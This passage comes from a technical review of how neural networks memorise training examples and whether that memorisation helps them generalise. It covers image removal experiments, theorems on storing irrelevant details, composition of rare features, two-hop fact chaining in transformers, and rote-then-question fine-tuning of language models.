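The difference of 0.8 points on ImageNet is modest, but the comparison probably understates the value of the useful memorised images. Removing a random 32% of the training set also removes about a third of the memorised images. The memorised group also included outliers and mislabelled images, whose removal may have improved accuracy. Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, criticise existing theories and experiments for grouping atypical examples with labelling errors,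 since memorising atypical examples can help but memorising errors can do harm.

The theory also predicts, more specifically, that many memorised images each help the network classify one or a few similar test images. Feldman and Zhang searched for pairs of training and test images from the same class in which the training image had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and an influence of at least 0.15 on the test image.

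| Dataset | Pairs | Test images in the pairs | Share of the test set | Test images with only one such training image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 35 | 33 | 0.33% | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,015 | 888 | 8.88% | 774 |
| ImageNet | 1,641 | 1,462 | 2.92% | 1,298 |

MNIST has many examples of each digit and little variation among them, so the theory predicts few pairs there.

Feldman and Zhang then retrained on CIFAR-100 without the training images in these pairs, which make up at most about 2% of the training set. Over 100 runs, average test accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. On the 888 paired test images, it fell from 72% to 45%, which accounts for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost. The removed images therefore contributed almost nothing to accuracy on the other 9,112 test images.

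Some of the pairs are artefacts of how people collected the photographs. When the influence was above 0.4, the two images were almost always near-duplicates, which are common in CIFAR-100, or came from the same set of photographs. In these cases the network is close to recalling a stored answer. But more than 80% of the influences were below 0.4, and most of those pairs are better evidence of generalisation because they showed similar-looking objects in unrelated photographs.

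Feldman and Zhang also tested where in the network memorisation happens. They trained a network on all of CIFAR-100, then froze the earlier layers and retrained the final layer on random subsets. Only 38 images had a memorisation score above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained whole networks. Leaving an image out of the final layer's training made little difference because the frozen layers had already learned to represent it much like other images of its class. Most memorisation therefore happens in the earlier layers.

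### The same test on language

Zheng and Jiang (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, repeated the removal experiment on three language tasks: judging whether a film review is positive, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and sorting questions by topic. They fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, and estimated each example's memorisation with an influence function instead of training thousands of models. An influence function uses the gradients and curvature of the loss to predict the effect of giving an example slightly less weight in training. Li and colleagues warn that this approximation is less accurate in deep networks, but Zheng and Jiang checked that it reproduced the pattern Feldman and Zhang had found on images.

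On all three tasks, removing the most memorised examples lowered test accuracy more than removing random ones. For the film reviews, removing the most memorised 30% lowered accuracy by 1.44 points, while removing a random 30% lowered it by 0.70. The effect is small, since on 1,821 test sentences these drops mean about 26 and 13 fewer correct answers.

Zheng and Jiang found that the most memorised reviews were atypical. In the most memorised tenth of negative reviews, 36% of the phrases were positive, compared with 23% in the average negative review. One of these reviews praised a film's "tremendous promise" before complaining about its clichés, and the model had to memorise the complimentary phrases most, which point towards the wrong label. In the sentence task, one of the most memorised examples required the model to infer that a man playing a keyboard is playing the piano. The words "keyboard"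 and "piano" were paired only twice in the training data.

*Datamodels* (2022) describes the image experiments as "some empirical support" for the idea that networks need to memorise atypical examples, a more cautious description than in the paper that reported them. The benefit may also extend to self-supervised learning, where a network trains without human labels. *Predicting memorization within Large Language Models fine-tuned for classification* (2024) cites a finding that memorisation can improve generalisation in this setting.

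### When a model has to store irrelevant details

Feldman's theorem only requires a model to remember labels. In *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020) prove that on some tasks, an accurate model also has to store details of its training examples that are useless for prediction. With $n$ examples of $d$ binary features each, every procedure that comes close enough to the lowest possible error satisfies

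$$I(X;M\mid P)\ge c\cdot nd$$

for some constant $c>0$. $X$ is the training set, $M$ the trained model and $P$ the true distribution of the data. The left side is the number of bits that the model reveals about its training set to somebody who already knows $P$ perfectly. Such a person already knows everything that could help with prediction, so these bits are all about accidental features of the training examples.

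In one task, a learner must say which kind a new case belongs to. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds and each case has 10,000 features, each 0 or 1. Each kind has fixed values for 600 of the features, and each of the rest is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The learner gets one example of each kind and cannot tell which 600 features are fixed.

A new case agrees with the stored example of its kind on all 600 fixed features and about half of the other 9,400, or about 5,300 in total. An unrelated example agrees with it on about 5,000. The closest of the 999 unrelated examples typically agrees on only about 5,160, so a learner that stored every feature would almost always find the right match. If it stored only 2,500 features of each example, the right match would agree on about 1,325 and the closest unrelated example on about 1,330, so the learner would be wrong about half the time. To find the right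 match reliably, it has to store far more than 2,500 features of each example, and about 94% of the features it stores are random.

The proof has to cover every possible method of compressing the examples, because storing a random selection of features might be a bad one. Brown and colleagues turn the problem into a game. Alice has one example of each kind and sends Bob a single message, which corresponds to the trained model. Bob then gets a new case of one of these kinds and has to name the kind. Alice doesn't know which case he will get.

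Only 6% of the features are fixed, so each feature of the new case has a correlation of only 0.06 with the same feature of the stored example. By a result called a strong data processing inequality, each bit the message contains about the stored example provides at most $0.06^2=0.0036$ bits about the new case. Bob needs roughly $\log_2 1{,}000\approx10$ bits to pick the right kind out of 1,000, so the message must contain about $10/0.0036\approx2{,}800$ bits about each stored example, however Alice encodes it. The actual proof is more complicated because Bob has to rule out all the other kinds at once. When the number of fixed features is just large enough for the task to be possible, the same calculation shows that the message must contain about 72% of the bits in each stored example.

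The second task resembles language modelling. Each kind of example has its own random string of bits, and a training example is the beginning of that string with some errors. The model has to predict the next bit after a beginning of any length. With only one example of a kind, there is no way to tell which of its bits are errors or which position will be tested, so the model has to store nearly the whole example, errors included.

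Brown and colleagues also trained simple classifiers and neural networks on artificial data from the first task. They then searched for the inputs that a trained model assigned most confidently to each kind, and this recovered more than 97% of the singletons' bits on average.

These theorems rely on data being scarce. *What must machine learning models memorize?* explains that a learner with many examples of a kind can work out the rules for that kind and discard the other details. In the task with 10,000 features, if two examples of the same kind differ in a feature, that feature isn't fixed for the kind. If there are $N$ equally common kinds, about 37% of the examples in a training set of size $N$ are singletons, but a training set several times larger than $N\ln N$ will usually have none.

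Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025), in *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, calculated how quickly the number of irrelevant bits a model needs to memorise falls as a kind gets more examples. On the task from Brown and colleagues, it falls roughly as $d/4^n$ for $n$ examples. When the task is to recognise points scattered around an unknown centre in $d$ dimensions, it falls much more slowly, roughly as $d/n$, so a model with ten examples would still need about a tenth as many irrelevant bits as a model with one. They argue that this second task is closer to what neural networks do, since networks tend to represent similar inputs as nearby points.

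The theorems also assume that the kinds are independent, so knowing about herons doesn't help the learner with owls. Brown and colleagues concede that this is a big simplification for real images and text. They expect weaker versions of their results to hold without this assumption, as long as useful and useless details occur together and the learner can't tell them apart.

Whether memorising improves accuracy depends on the general properties of the data. Cheng and Barber (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Is Memorization Helpful or Harmful?* about linear models with more parameters than examples. Under some prior distributions, the best predictions require training error far below the noise level, while under others, fitting the data that closely makes predictions worse.

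### Whether the storing causes the gain

The removal experiments can't show on their own that memorising the removed examples helped, because they also take away the information in those examples. The experimenters made this problem worse by choosing images with high memorisation scores, meaning that a network trained only on the other images tends to get their labels wrong. Such images are likely to contain information that no other image can replace, whereas many random images are redundant. Removing the high-scoring images should therefore reduce accuracy more than removing random ones, however the network uses them.

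Removing memorised examples may not produce a network that memorises less. In *The Privacy Onion Effect*, Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) removed the training examples most vulnerable to a privacy attack and retrained. Other examples that had been safe then became vulnerable to the same attack. If memorisation scores behave the same way, the removal experiments compare two networks that both memorise a lot, but from different data.

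The pairs in CIFAR-100 are evidence against part of this objection. When the photographs were removed, nearly all of the loss in accuracy was on the 888 test images that resembled them. If the photographs had mainly taught the network general facts about their classes, removing them should have slightly reduced accuracy on many test images. The network therefore probably used each photograph to classify a small group of similar images, as the theory assumes.

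Feldman's theorem avoids the objection because it compares learners that have the same data. In the worked example, the learner that guesses on singletons receives all 334 of them and does worse only because it doesn't retain their labels. But the theorem describes an idealised setting, and the experiments provide only indirect evidence that real datasets are similar enough to it.

For a true singleton, it may be impossible to separate learning from memorising. Suppose a network sees one photograph of a heron in flight and can then recognise other herons in flight. Because of coupling, it will also label the original photograph correctly, which it probably wouldn't have done without training on it. This difference gives the photograph a high memorisation score by definition, so learning anything useful from the only example of a kind counts as memorising its label. The objection has more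 force against the stronger claim that networks also benefit from storing a photograph's irrelevant details. That claim is based on a theorem by Brown and colleagues, which the removal experiments don't test.

Differentially private training keeps every example in the training set but restricts how much any single one can change the model. Feldman cites results in which it lowered accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on MNIST, and from 92.8% to 82.7% on a dataset of house numbers. The images that private models get wrong tend to be atypical, as the theory predicts. But the method also adds noise throughout training, which can damage ordinary learning.

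In 2017, Arpit and others used regularisation to make networks much worse at fitting random labels, and in several cases accuracy on normal test data hardly changed. They concluded that networks don't need to memorise. Feldman replies that nearly all of these networks still fitted their true training labels almost perfectly while getting at most 78% of test images right, so they must have memorised many labels. Only two of the techniques reduced training accuracy noticeably, to about 97%. With those two, networks that were worse at fitting random labels also did worse on the test.

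*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) proposes limiting memorisation more directly, by penalising it during training.

The evidence so far supports the coverage claim, most strongly for images. A stored photograph helps the network with later photographs that resemble it, and most of that help disappears when the photograph is removed. These experiments don't test the scaffolding claim, because none of them involves teaching the network a different ability afterwards. In Feldman's model, a stored example helps only with cases of its own kind, although *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends the idea to new combinations of rare features.

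## How memorised pieces combine to answer new cases

A stored example can also help with other kinds of cases if the model stores the example's parts separately and can recombine them. Suppose a café has kept three bills: 3 euros for a plain coffee, 5 for a coffee with ginger syrup and 4 for a coffee with oat milk. Nobody has ordered syrup and oat milk together, but the bills are enough to work out that a coffee with both costs 6 euros.

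### Rare features that add up

Zhou, Ma and Ge prove a general version of this in *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*. In their model, each example contains a few features from a very large set, and its label is the sum of those features' true weights plus random noise. Feature frequencies follow a power law, so the $i$-th most common feature occurs in a share of examples proportional to $1/i^{\alpha}$. The learner has far fewer examples than features and, as in the theorems on benign overfitting, chooses the smallest-norm weights among those that fit the examples most closely.

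In the café, the features are the items on the menu, and syrup and oat milk are the rare ones. The bills give three equations:

$$w_{\text{coffee}}=3,\qquad w_{\text{coffee}}+w_{\text{syrup}}=5,\qquad w_{\text{coffee}}+w_{\text{oat}}=4$$

The weights are therefore 3, 2 and 1. Items that appear on no bill get a weight of zero, because any other value would increase the norm without improving the fit. For the new order, the model adds 3, 2 and 1 and gets the right price.

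If the model had not fitted the syrup bill and had given syrup a weight of zero, it would be wrong by 2 euros on every order with syrup. Memorising an example therefore helps more here than in Feldman's model. A model that learns a hundred rare features, each from a single example, gives the right answers for all 4,950 pairs of those features.

This works only because syrup and oat milk appeared on separate bills. If the only bill with either item had both, at 6 euros, the smallest-norm solution would split the extra 3 euros equally and get both prices wrong. The proof shows that this seldom happens if feature frequencies fall quickly enough, because few examples then contain more than one rare feature. The power-law bounds require $\alpha$ to be above 1 without noise and above 2 with noise. In simulations with 1,000 examples and 10,000 features, errors rose when $\alpha$ was as low as 1.

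Now suppose the prices are noisy. The café has sold thousands of plain coffees at slightly different prices, and no single weight can fit them all, so the model learns a weight close to their average. But there is only one bill with syrup, and the model fits it exactly. If noise made that bill half a euro too high, the weight for syrup will also be half a euro too high. The model therefore memorises noise mainly where it has only one example to learn from.

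A weight learned from one example has an error with a variance of about $\sigma^2$, the variance of the noise. If a test case combines $t$ such features, their errors are independent and the variances add up, so the expected squared error is at most about

$$\sigma^2 t$$

With a noise variance of 0.25 and three rare features, this gives 0.75, a typical error of just under 0.9 euros. The formal theorem is slightly weaker because it multiplies this term by the logarithm of the number of features and adds smaller terms for errors in the common features and for features that never occurred in training.

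A linear model adds up its features by construction, so the theorem assumes that the model can compose and shows how much memorisation then helps. A wrong label also does more damage in such a model. For example, one mistyped syrup bill would make the model misprice every order with syrup. Zhou and colleagues note that memorising mislabelled or misleading rare features can hurt composition.

### Sums of handwritten digits

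Zhou and colleagues then tried neural networks on another task that involves adding, which was to predict the sum of three handwritten digits from MNIST. In 32,000 training inputs, 0 occurred 77,435 times and 8 only 955 times. The digit 9 was the rarest, and the researchers varied how often it occurred. Every test input contained at least one 9, in handwriting the network had not seen, and most of the digit combinations in the test were new.

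Three of the networks processed each image separately and then combined the results. One added three numbers, one used a trained linear layer, and one used a small two-layer network. All three did well on the test. A fourth network did much worse. It took in the three images stacked together, like the colour channels of one photograph, so it mixed them from its first layer.

For a harder test, the experimenters added ten characters from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten letters from many alphabets, and gave them values from 0 to 9. Each character occurred exactly once in training, as one of the three images in an input. The test inputs contained two of these characters together, which never happened in training. The drawings were the same ones used in training, so this tested whether a network could combine two stored values, not whether it could recognise a character in new handwriting.

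The experimenters trained each network once without weight decay and once with a strong setting of 0.5, to discourage memorisation. Lower losses are better:

| Network | Test loss, no weight decay | Test loss, strong weight decay | Training loss, without / with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds three outputs | 0.18 | 2.87 | 0.0004 / 0.0245 |
| Linear layer | 0.17 | 1.55 | 0.0004 / 0.0505 |
| Two-layer combination | 0.14 | 0.64 | 0.0010 / 0.0264 |
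| Images stacked together | 22.97 | 23.65 | 0.0023 / 0.0375 |

If the loss is the mean squared error, as in the theory, weight decay increased the first network's typical error from about 0.4 to 1.7. Both conditions used the same training data, so unlike the experiments that remove examples, this comparison doesn't take away any information. But weight decay restrains everything a network learns, so it could also have made the networks worse at recognising ordinary digits. The low training losses make this unlikely to be the whole explanation. But they are weak evidence of whether a network stored the ten characters, because errors on about ten inputs out of 32,000 hardly change the average. Memorisation scores for those inputs would be better evidence.

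The fourth network also fitted its training data closely, but this did not help it on the new pairs. Even a network that ignored the two characters and guessed their average value would have a squared error of only about 15 if it got the third image right. The gain in the other networks therefore came from both memorisation and an architecture able to compose.

### Networks of lookup tables

*Learning and Memorization* (Chatterjee, 2018) was an early demonstration that a system can generalise by combining stored pieces, without gradient descent. The task was to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9 in black-and-white MNIST images. A lookup table has one row for every possible pattern of its inputs. For each row, it counts the training examples of each class with that pattern and outputs the more common class, or picks one at random if the counts are equal.

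Chatterjee used many small tables because a single table for whole images would be almost empty. An image has 784 pixels, so that table would need $2^{784}$ rows, far more than 60,000 training images could fill. The network had five layers of 1,024 small tables each, followed by one output table. Each table took eight inputs, chosen at random from the pixels or from the previous layer's outputs, and stored the correct class of the whole image for each pattern of inputs. The network classified 89% of the training images and 87% of the test images correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

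A table with eight inputs has only 256 rows, so each row covers an average of 234 training images. Nearly every small pattern in a new image has occurred in the training set, even though the whole image has not. But eight pixels contain little information, and the first-layer tables were right on only 61% of training images on average. Later layers combine these weak answers. A table in the second layer can depend on up to 64 pixels and one in the third on up to 512, while each still has only 256 rows to fill.

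Each table in an added layer is also at least as accurate on the training data as its best input. The table could copy that input, and taking the majority in each row does at least as well as copying. Average training accuracy rose to 74% in the second layer, 83% in the third and 88% in the fifth.

Chatterjee then varied the size of the tables:

| Inputs per table | Rows per table | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Training accuracy on random labels |
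|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 66% | 66% | 51% |
| 8 | 256 | 89% | 87% | 60% |
| 12 | 4,096 | 99% | 90% | 82% |
| 14 | 16,384 | 100% | 83% | 92% |
| 16 | 65,536 | 100% | 66% | 98% |

With 16 inputs, each table has more rows than there are training images. It fits the training set perfectly, but new images often fall on empty rows because the stored pieces are too specific to reuse.

Chatterjee describes the procedure as pure memorisation because it only records counts. By the memorisation score, though, the tables with eight inputs memorise very little about individual images, since removing one image seldom changes the majority in a row. Their average score, estimated from the generalisation gap, is about 0.02. With 12 inputs, which gave the highest test accuracy, the gap was 0.09. The experiment therefore mainly shows that stored counts can generalise when a network combines them. It is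 only weak evidence that storing individual examples helps. The tables also did worse than a convolutional network, a standard type for images, which classified 98% of the test images correctly.

### Chaining two stored facts

Unlike adding up three numbers, chaining facts requires a network to work in a particular order, because the second lookup depends on the result of the first. To say what year Barack's wife was born, a model that has stored the two facts separately must first find Michelle and then her year of birth. Researchers call this a two-hop question, and Michelle is the bridge between the hops.

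In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of network used in language models, on an artificial world with 2,000 entities and 20 facts about each. The training data contained every fact on its own, plus two-hop examples, which combine two facts. They kept 5% of the facts out of all two-hop examples and included about seven such examples for each remaining fact.

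The network fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps, but at that point it correctly answered at most 9.2% of new two-hop questions about the 95% of facts that were not reserved. After about 50 times as much training, it answered nearly all of them correctly, a delayed improvement known as grokking. On questions that combined two facts from the reserved 5%, its accuracy was still zero after 2 million steps, although it had memorised both facts and could combine others.

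Wang and colleagues traced the cause by replacing internal values in the network and watching how its answers changed. The lower layers looked up the first fact and produced the bridge, and the upper layers then looked up the second fact. Information in a transformer passes through the layers in one direction, so once the network has found the bridge, it can no longer use facts stored only in the lower layers. The network learns to store a second copy of a fact in the upper layers only if that fact is the second hop in some training example.

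The same network did better at comparisons, such as which of two people is older. It could look up both ages at the same time in the lower layers, and after long training it correctly compared people whose ages it had never compared before. So whether it could combine stored facts depended on the order in which the task required them.

Memorisation played two opposite roles in the two-hop experiment. It supplied the single facts that the network could combine to answer new questions, but it also let the network fit the training data by storing the answer to each two-hop example separately. For the 38,000 facts used in those examples, separate storage required about 312,000 items, while chaining the facts required at most two copies of each, or 76,000. With more two-hop examples per fact, separate storage requires even more items. With 18 examples per fact, the network answered 96.7% of new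 questions correctly before it had finished fitting the training data. Enlarging the dataset without changing this ratio did not have the same effect.

### Where and how the network stores a fact

Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, tested the explanation by removing chosen facts from the second position in all two-hop training examples. The network failed on new questions that needed those facts in second position, even if it had used them in first position. Other questions were unaffected.

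They also trained a network on two-hop examples alone. It still learned to answer new two-hop questions, but much later than a network that also had the single facts. The scaffolding claim predicts this kind of benefit. But the single facts also gave the second network information that the first had to infer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of storing them.

A more direct test is to change how a network stores the facts and see whether it can then chain them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, did this in two ways. First, they continued training only the upper layers of a trained network on the reserved facts, presented as internal states instead of words. They added no two-hop examples, but accuracy on the questions that had failed before rose substantially.

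The second method ran the same four layers twice, so that a fact stored once was available for both hops. Accuracy rose from near chance to 97% on questions whose second fact had never appeared in a two-hop example, and reached 84% on questions where neither fact had appeared in one. A network with a more modern design reached 83% and 54% on the same two kinds of question. The ordinary and looped networks trained on the same facts, so the difference came from how they could use what they stored.

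Looping has not solved the problem in general. In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) taught 2,000 new facts to networks with shared layers that could already chain facts. The networks could quickly use a new fact in the first hop, but to use one in the second hop they needed either another long period of training or many more examples that included the new facts.

*DiscoLoop* (2026) uses a stricter test with two separate groups of entities, only one of which appears in two-hop training examples. *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) adopted this test, with only a pair of two-hop examples for each fact in that group. Neither an ordinary transformer nor a looped one got more than 1.2% of questions about the other group right. Zhang and Chen then designed a network that passes the bridge to the second loop in the same form as an ordinary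 input word. When they trained it to predict only the answers, two of its three versions got 98% to 100% right.

But language models learn to predict every token, and with that training the best version peaked at an average of 78% and then declined. It could still recall both facts during the decline, so the decline came from the second hop, not from a failure to recall the facts. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) links success to another condition, which concerns the training data. The network has to form a shared representation of the facts it has practised combining and the facts it has only seen alone.

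### Composition in large language models

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, fine-tuned four large language models on invented facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The models could recall each fact, but they did no better than chance when asked directly where Russ's spouse was born. They did well if they first wrote out who the spouse was, which split the two-hop question into two single lookups.

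Balesni and colleagues also forced one of the models to learn the first facts in its lower layers and the second facts in its upper layers. It still couldn't chain them, so having the facts in the right order was not enough, possibly because the upper layers learned their facts from questions that named the person in words. In Zhang and colleagues' successful experiment, the upper layers learned from internal states like those they would receive in a two-hop question.

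The four models could combine invented facts that had appeared in the same training document, and could often combine an invented fact with one from pretraining. For example, after learning that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python, a model could often say who created Kevin's favourite language. Facts learned in a short fine-tuning phase may therefore be harder to combine than those learned in pretraining.

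Newer models are better at this. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, tested models on real facts without letting them write out any steps. GPT-4 answered 9.7% of two-hop questions correctly, while the much newer Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop questions correctly. A model tested on real facts may have stored the answer to the whole question, so Greenblatt chose unusual combinations of facts to make this less likely. One question was which element has an atomic number equal to the number of representatives Colorado has in the US House.

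*ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) first checked that each model could recall every fact a question needed. Without writing out their reasoning, three large open models then combined two facts from memory 37% to 64% of the time, and four facts at most 12% of the time. When the prompt supplied the facts, under invented names and mixed with irrelevant ones, all three models answered every two-fact question correctly. The models could therefore combine two facts reliably, but not when they had to retrieve both from memory.

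## How facts learned by rote acquire meaning later

The language models that failed to chain invented facts had learned them from ordinary sentences, which conveyed what each fact meant. In the Gene Finley experiment, Wu and colleagues withheld the meaning until a second phase of training, so this experiment is the most direct test of the scaffolding claim.

### Memorising first and explaining afterwards

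The facts covered five relations, including a book's author, a country's capital and a person's mother, with 100 invented facts for each. Each relation had its own new token, which had no meaning at first because its values were random. In the rote phase, the model memorised strings in which this token joined two names, such as Gene Finley and Cody Ross. In the question phase, it trained on prompts in ordinary language with the right answers, but only for some of the facts and often for a single epoch. The tests used the other facts, ten new phrasings for each relation, and translations. For the author relation, the model might train on "The author of" followed by a title, and later be asked who deserves credit for writing the book.

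Most of the experiments used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model with 1.5 billion parameters. For the author relation, with 50 facts and one wording in the question phase, the results depended on the length of the rote phase:

| Epochs of rote learning | Strings completed correctly | Accuracy on new phrasings | Probability of the right answer on new phrasings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.08 |
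| 6 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.62 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.69 |

Most of the improvement between 3 and 6 epochs came from storing more facts. After 3 epochs the model could complete only 48% of the strings, and it can't answer a question about a fact it hasn't stored. From 6 epochs on it could complete them all, and accuracy rose by only another 9 points. The probability of the right answer still rose from 0.41 to 0.69, which newly stored facts can't explain. The cause could be deeper memorisation or the extra update steps.

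The question phase needed very little data. After 10 or 20 epochs of rote learning, training on one author fact in one wording for eight epochs gave an accuracy of about 0.76 on new phrasings. In a larger model, Llama2-7B, training on one fact gave 0.44 after 5 epochs of rote learning and 0.81 after 20. The smaller model needed 50 facts per relation to reach an average of about 0.76 across all five relations. All eight models Wu and colleagues tried, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, improved in the question phase.

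After a question phase in English only, the model could also answer questions in Spanish, German, Japanese and Chinese, though it gave the right answers less probability in each successive language. When the experimenters translated the names as well, the model could no longer recall the facts.

### What the question phase teaches

A pretrained model has already learned what a mother is and how people ask about one in several languages. The rote phase adds the pairs of names, so the model lacks only the connection between the meaningless token and motherhood. If the question phase teaches that connection, that would explain why one example can be nearly enough and why the benefit extends to other phrasings and languages at once.

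An ablation supports this explanation. Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment without the token, so the model memorised bare pairs of names. The same question phase then raised the probability of the right answer slightly for the trained wording and not at all for new phrasings. Memorising the pairs was therefore not enough; the stored string also had to contain something that could take on the meaning of the question.

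In another experiment, a model that had finished the question phase memorised 100 new facts per relation using the same tokens. It then assigned high probability to the right answers to ordinary questions about the new facts, without any question training on them. The token had acquired its meaning before the model memorised these facts, so rote learning doesn't have to come first. This fits a little awkwardly with the view of rote learning as scaffolding. The same flexibility is also a risk, because further training can give stored facts a harmful meaning.

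The model's internal states changed as this explanation predicts. Wu and colleagues compared the state after a name and token with the state after a full question, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two states point in the same direction. During the question phase, similarity to the trained wording rose from 0.87 to 0.90, and similarity to new phrasings rose from 0.58 to 0.71. Similarity to unrelated text stayed at 0.50.

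States for the same relation also moved closer together. Average similarity within relations exceeded that between relations by 0.058 before training, 0.191 after 20 epochs of rote learning and 0.258 after the question phase. Wu and colleagues interpret this as the model learning relational structure by rote. But each relation had its own token, and they measured the states at that token, so some clustering would appear as soon as the model could tell the five tokens apart. The growing similarity to new phrasings is better evidence, though it could accompany the improvement without causing it.

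It is less clear how specific the token's new meaning is. Each invented name is the subject of only one fact, so a model that answered every question about Gene Finley with "Cody Ross" would do as well as one that had connected the token with mothers. One could separate these possibilities by teaching the model both Gene Finley's mother and Gene Finley's school and checking whether it confuses them. The unrelated prompts in the experiment instead consisted of the name followed by small talk, for example about the weather. Over five runs, the average accuracies were:

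| What follows the name or contains it | After the rote phase | After the question phase |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the name alone) | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| The trained wording | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| New phrasings | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| Small talk | 0.03 | 0.26 |

This measure is lenient, as the first row shows, because it counts an answer as correct if the right name appears anywhere in the model's continuation. Given only "Gene Finley", the model presumably passes by reciting the stored string. Recitation may also explain the model's score of 0.38 on new phrasings before the question phase. The question phase added 37 points to that score, bringing it to 0.75. After that phase, the model also gave the stored name in response to small talk about a quarter of the time.

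A stricter measure is the probability that the right name comes immediately after the prompt. It rose from nearly 0 to 0.18 for new phrasings and stayed near 0 for small talk. This measure is probably too strict, because a model that answers in a full sentence starts with other words. Small talk also doesn't call for a name, so the low probability there doesn't show that the model can distinguish one relation from another.

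### Comparison with ordinary fine-tuning

To compare rote learning with another way of storing facts, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on the facts in ordinary wording and tested both methods on new phrasings, averaging over the five relations:

| Method | Wordings used in training | Training tokens | Accuracy on new phrasings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning, 6 epochs | 1 | 66,000 | 0.55 |
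| Ordinary fine-tuning, 10 epochs | 1 | 110,000 | 0.52 |
| 10 rote epochs, then 50 facts per relation | 1 | 105,500 | 0.76 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, 1 epoch | 10 | 239,000 | 0.91 |
| 10 rote epochs, then 10 facts per relation | 10 | 123,900 | 0.89 |
| 10 rote epochs, then 50 facts per relation | 10 | 219,500 | 0.91 |

The models in the second and third rows had nearly the same amount of training. Ten epochs on 500 facts means 5,000 presentations with either method, and the question phase adds only 250, so training length can't account for the 24-point difference. But both models were trained on every fact at least ten times, so this compares two ways of memorising and doesn't show that more memorisation is better. With ten wordings, ordinary fine-tuning did as well as the two-phase method when both used a similar number of tokens, although the two-phase method could get close with about half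 as many.

Using a real wording instead of the token in the rote phase worked less well. The model could still learn a second wording in the question phase, but its answers to the first wording got worse and its accuracy on other phrasings fell noticeably. This may be because heavy repetition ties the wording too closely to the memorised facts, while a new token has no earlier meaning to lose.

The method also had side effects. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the model's score fell from 0.39 to 0.33 during the rote phase and recovered to 0.40 after the question phase. Wu and colleagues conclude that unrelated knowledge survives. But on multiple-choice questions about ten unrelated relations between real entities, accuracy fell from 0.71 to 0.55 at a learning rate that taught the new facts well, and to 0.41 at a higher rate.

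### Reversed and chained questions

Asking for a fact in the opposite direction is a harder test than rephrasing the question. *The Future of Facts* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that fine-tuning a model on "A is B" doesn't teach it "B is A". For example, a model may be able to name a woman's child but be unable to name her when asked who the child's mother is.

Wu and colleagues had the model memorise 100 mother-child pairs, then trained it on reversed statements ("B is the child of A") for 50 of them. On the other 50, accuracy rose from 0 to 0.26, or about 13 questions, and longer rote phases gave better results. Ordinary fine-tuning reached only 0.01. Even with the rote phase, the model couldn't reverse most of the held-out pairs, though it answered every question correctly when the prompt contained the fact.

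Another experiment tested two-hop questions, such as where A's child studied, given that A is the mother of B and B studied at C. It used ordinary sentences without a meaningless token. The model first memorised who was whose mother, for between 0 and 20 epochs. It then trained for 15 epochs on both those facts and where each child studied, but never on a question that combined the two.

| Epochs of memorising the first relation | Accuracy when generating an answer | Accuracy with 100 options |
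|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| 15 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| 20 | 0.36 | 0.16 |

Wu and colleagues take this as preliminary evidence that deeper memorisation helps reasoning, but the evidence is weak. Generation accuracy didn't change through 15 epochs, then jumped at the last setting, 20 epochs. If the model had become better at combining the facts, it should also have become better at picking the right school from the list, but it didn't between 15 and 20 epochs. The more lenient measure may have counted schools that the model mentioned in passing. The result also comes from only one pair of relations, so the jump might not reappear if the experiment were repeated. With both facts in the prompt, accuracy was 0.95, so the model could do the inference, but it rarely did so with facts it had to recall.

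In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in the same small Qwen model. They fine-tuned it on biomedical facts it didn't know, such as which gene is active in embryos and which drug targets that gene. It recalled 99.8% of the facts but correctly answered only 7.8% of the questions that required combining two of them.

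They then copied the model's internal state for the entity named in the question from one layer to another. This added no new information, but it raised accuracy to 44% with the most effective layers. Many of the facts were therefore present in the network but in the wrong place for the second step. That figure is an upper bound on what moving information can achieve, because finding the best layers required knowing the right answers.

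Dai and colleagues also followed individual facts during training. After the model had memorised the facts, the stored information sometimes spread to more layers and the model eventually began to chain them, but sometimes the spread stopped before chaining began. They attribute the early stops to the loss, which becomes so small once recall is perfect that further training hardly changes the network. When they added a training objective that aligned a middle layer with a deeper one where the facts were stored, chaining accuracy in the Qwen model nearly doubled. Extra rote training might sometimes make facts usable, but training aimed at where the network stores them seems more reliable.

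### Facts that depend on their original wording

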